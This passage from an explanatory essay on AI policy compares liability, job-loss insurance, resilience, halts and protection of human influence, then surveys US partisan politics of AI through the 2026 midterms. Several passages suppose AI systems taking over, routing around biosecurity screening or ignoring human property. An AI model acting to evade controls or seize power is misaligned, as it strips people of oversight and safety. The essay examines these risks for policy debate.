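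The high damages are meant to make companies avoid near misses, because nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) makes the same argument for punishing smaller harms that could easily have been much worse. The attack on Hugging Face was a harm of this kind. A separate post, also called *Foom Liability*, argues for liability over any likely pause and suggests that the most ambitious laboratories carry $10 billion to $100 billion of insurance.

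This policy assumes that near misses happen more often than catastrophes and come before them. Yudkowsky doubts that people will get useful warnings of this kind, but he said the rule might help if governments enforced it worldwide. Worldwide enforcement would bring back much of the need for international power.

Hanson's second measure is insurance against sudden mass unemployment. *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* proposes splitting shares in a worldwide fund of stocks, bonds and property into two parts. Workers buy one part, which pays out if, by a given date, the proportion of people in the labour force has fallen from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years. Investors buy the other, which pays out if this doesn't happen. If a whole share costs $100 and the workers' part costs $5, these prices imply a roughly 5% chance of mass unemployment.

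Hanson calculates that insuring a job that pays $30,000 a year against a 1% yearly risk of loss would cost about $300 a year. That buys one payment of $30,000, a year's wages. If investments earn 5%, a worker needs $600,000 to replace the wage permanently, and insuring that much would cost about $6,000 a year. The $300 policy is enough only if AI makes investments grow extremely fast, as Hanson expects. It pays nothing if jobs disappear over fifteen years instead of ten, and it is worthless after a takeover by AIs that ignore human property.

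### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage when things go wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of phishing, where criminals send emails to trick people into revealing passwords. Marketers and criminals can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so the better defences are email filters, safer browsers and staff training. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences no matter who designed them.

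Such screening would also hinder an AI that orders proteins by email, as in Yudkowsky's example, though he would expect a superintelligence to find another route. Resilience helps only if people survive the early shocks and have time to repair the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognize that the policies that suit their view conflict with those meant to guard against superintelligence. They favour open models and competing regulators because these spread power, but they admit that both could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. This is sensible if AI improves slowly enough for governments to react, but nobody can take back an open model after people have downloaded it.

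They also argue that nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands, creates new dangers. If thousands of products use the same model, one flaw in it affects them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Since open models are only months behind the best closed ones, restrictions may do little more than give people time to prepare.

### Protecting human influence

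Because Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI obeys, they want to measure and protect that influence directly. They would track which decisions AIs make and measure AI's share of national income separately from those of labour and capital. They would also track how complicated new laws are, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to subsidize human work in important sectors. It also suggests giving people AI delegates that could argue for their interests as quickly as other AIs argue for companies.

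Kulveit and colleagues consider most limits on AI to be stopgaps. The more a rule costs a company, the more the company gains by evading it. Their account of the problem is more developed than their solution, and they acknowledge that nobody has a compelling vision of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep meaningful influence.

### The policies compared

The table shows how much each policy would help against five dangers if governments or companies carried it out well.

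| Policy | Sudden takeover | Takeover after steady progress | Sudden mass job loss | Gradual disempowerment | Misuse by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced halt | A lot, while it lasts | A lot, while it lasts | Delays it | Delays it, but concentrates power | Limits new abilities only |
| Tests and conditional pauses | Little without warning signs | A lot, if tests reveal the danger | None | Almost none | Some |
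| Liability for developers | Only if near misses come first | Some | None | Almost none | Some, if courts can trace the harm |
| Job-loss insurance | None | None | A lot, if workers buy enough | Provides money but not control | None |
| Resilience | Little | Some | Some, through welfare and training | Some, if it keeps power spread out | A lot |
| Protecting human influence | Little | Some | Some, through taxes | Most of any policy, perhaps briefly | Little |
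| Waiting | Possibly fatal | Dangerous near the end | Leaves workers uninsured | Dangerous if influence is hard to regain | Leaves gaps open |

Even a halt to AI development would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment than one might expect, because MIRI's proposed treaty would let people keep using existing AI. Companies could go on replacing workers with it for years.

No policy does well in every column, but better information helps in most of them. MIRI's treaty relies on whistleblowers and inspectors to find secret projects. Christiano's proposals depend on honest test results, and Hanson's formula only works if a court can find out which warning signs were present. Kulveit and colleagues want statistics that nobody yet collects. Narayanan and Kapoor say both sides of their dispute support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, although by May 2026 they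 had seen no concrete federal action on any of these.

People can support the same rules for opposite reasons. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI "deeply wrong" but says their policy conclusions may be correct, because abnormal technology makes strong defences even more important. On jobs, a Carnegie Endowment paper looks for policies that work whether AI creates jobs or destroys them, and recommends better data and trials of wage insurance. Yudkowsky could fairly object that information is not enough by itself, because even if an audit proved that a company was about to build something deadly, somebody would still need the power to stop it.

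### Left and right

Republicans and Democrats have worried about AI to a similar degree. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Among Republicans, 50% were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of Democrats.

In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They can't all have voted for Democrats. If 55% of voters did, and every one of them expected more harm than good, about a quarter of the other voters must have agreed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports another exit poll, in which 56% called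 AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. Neither poll shows how many people fear an AI takeover, since a voter who dislikes data centres may be thinking about her electricity bill.

Politicians have also worked across party lines. In 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced AI before release. Companies that released a system without taking part in the testing would pay $1 million a day. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would also have to draft options for controlling superintelligence, "including potential nationalization".

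Hawley and Sanders, a socialist, have proposed separate AI bills that would both let the federal government stop a private company from releasing a product. They had already worked together on a bill to cap credit-card interest rates.

Other Republicans strongly disagree with Hawley. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, attacked his bill and quoted Dean Ball, who had advised Trump's White House on AI earlier that year. Ball called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

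In September 2026 a less drastic bill seemed to have a chance of passing. Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was writing it with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Cruz said it would deal with catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were also considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

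Democrats disagree with one another too. Sanders wants a ban, and Representative Ro Khanna wants the government to certify new models and create a new agency. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, stresses "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". He received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future, a group that wants light regulation.

These splits happen because AI raises several old questions at once, and a person's usual party can't settle all of them. Conservatives who distrust government don't want an agency that can veto software, while those who distrust Silicon Valley may think only such an agency is strong enough to control it. Progressives who want to restrain rich companies need a powerful state to do it, but other people on the left fear what that state could do with AI surveillance. Both parties also include people who expect new technology to make the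 country richer and people who mainly see its effects on their towns and jobs.

The Trump administration has not been consistent either. Trump dismisses calls to slow AI down as "negative forces" and prefers to let companies police themselves. Yet Yeni Şafak reports that his administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Few regulations would allow such drastic measures. Christiano was also head of safety at the administration's main AI agency until 2026.

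### Doomers and accelerationists

People also often divide the debate between "doomers", who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and "accelerationists", who want to build it faster. The term "accelerationist" spread through "effective accelerationism", an online movement that began around 2022. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of Leading the Future's main donors, endorsed accelerationism in a 2023 manifesto.

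Forecasts about how dangerous AI is and preferences about how fast to build it can combine in different ways. Someone might think AI is very dangerous and still want the United States to build it quickly, for fear that China will get there first. Someone else might think an AI takeover is impossible and want to slow AI down to save jobs. Hanson's p(doom) is very low and he dislikes most early regulation, but he would make AI companies pay enormous damages. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most restrictions on models and expect AI to spread slowly even without them.

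The leaders of the AI companies fit this scale especially badly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, builds some of the most advanced AI and has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at one in four. In September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. He was worried about swarms of AI agents taking over the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him about slowing down. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

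Later that month all four signed an accord with Trump, as did the heads of Google and Nvidia. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and mainly covers measures such as internal and external safety audits, but leaves room for later regulation. People who disagreed about whether AI should slow down and what it might do therefore supported the same measure.

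But the accord may have attracted such different people because it requires so little of them. A company can sign it to reduce a danger, to reassure customers or to discourage Congress from passing a stricter law. The signatures would be better evidence of agreement if companies faced consequences for breaking the accord.

### Whether the parties will sort

These views could still split along party lines. Climate change once divided Americans much less than it does now, and in 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, promised to cap carbon emissions. Once a party's donors, voters and leaders agree on an issue, its politicians who disagree have good reason to keep quiet.

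The 2026 midterms offer some evidence that this has started. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and dozens of them had campaigned against the technology industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million, also mostly to Republicans, and Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) says that "pro-acceleration" groups struggled to turn their money into victories. These results would give Democrats good reason to run against AI companies, and Republicans would have reason to defend the companies if they wanted their money.

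However, the two biggest AI groups in the election each supported candidates from both parties. Public First, which wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won, though many had safe seats. Candidates also didn't always side with the group that funded their campaigns. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

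Even if the parties do divide over AI, a vote for regulation won't show which danger a politician is worried about. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, spoke of human extinction in his victory speech, while others in his party campaigned against data centres. These Democrats might vote together to regulate AI companies and then disagree about whether to ban superintelligence.

Democrats are unlikely to get a major AI law before 2029 without Republican help, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto any that pass. After the election, Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.
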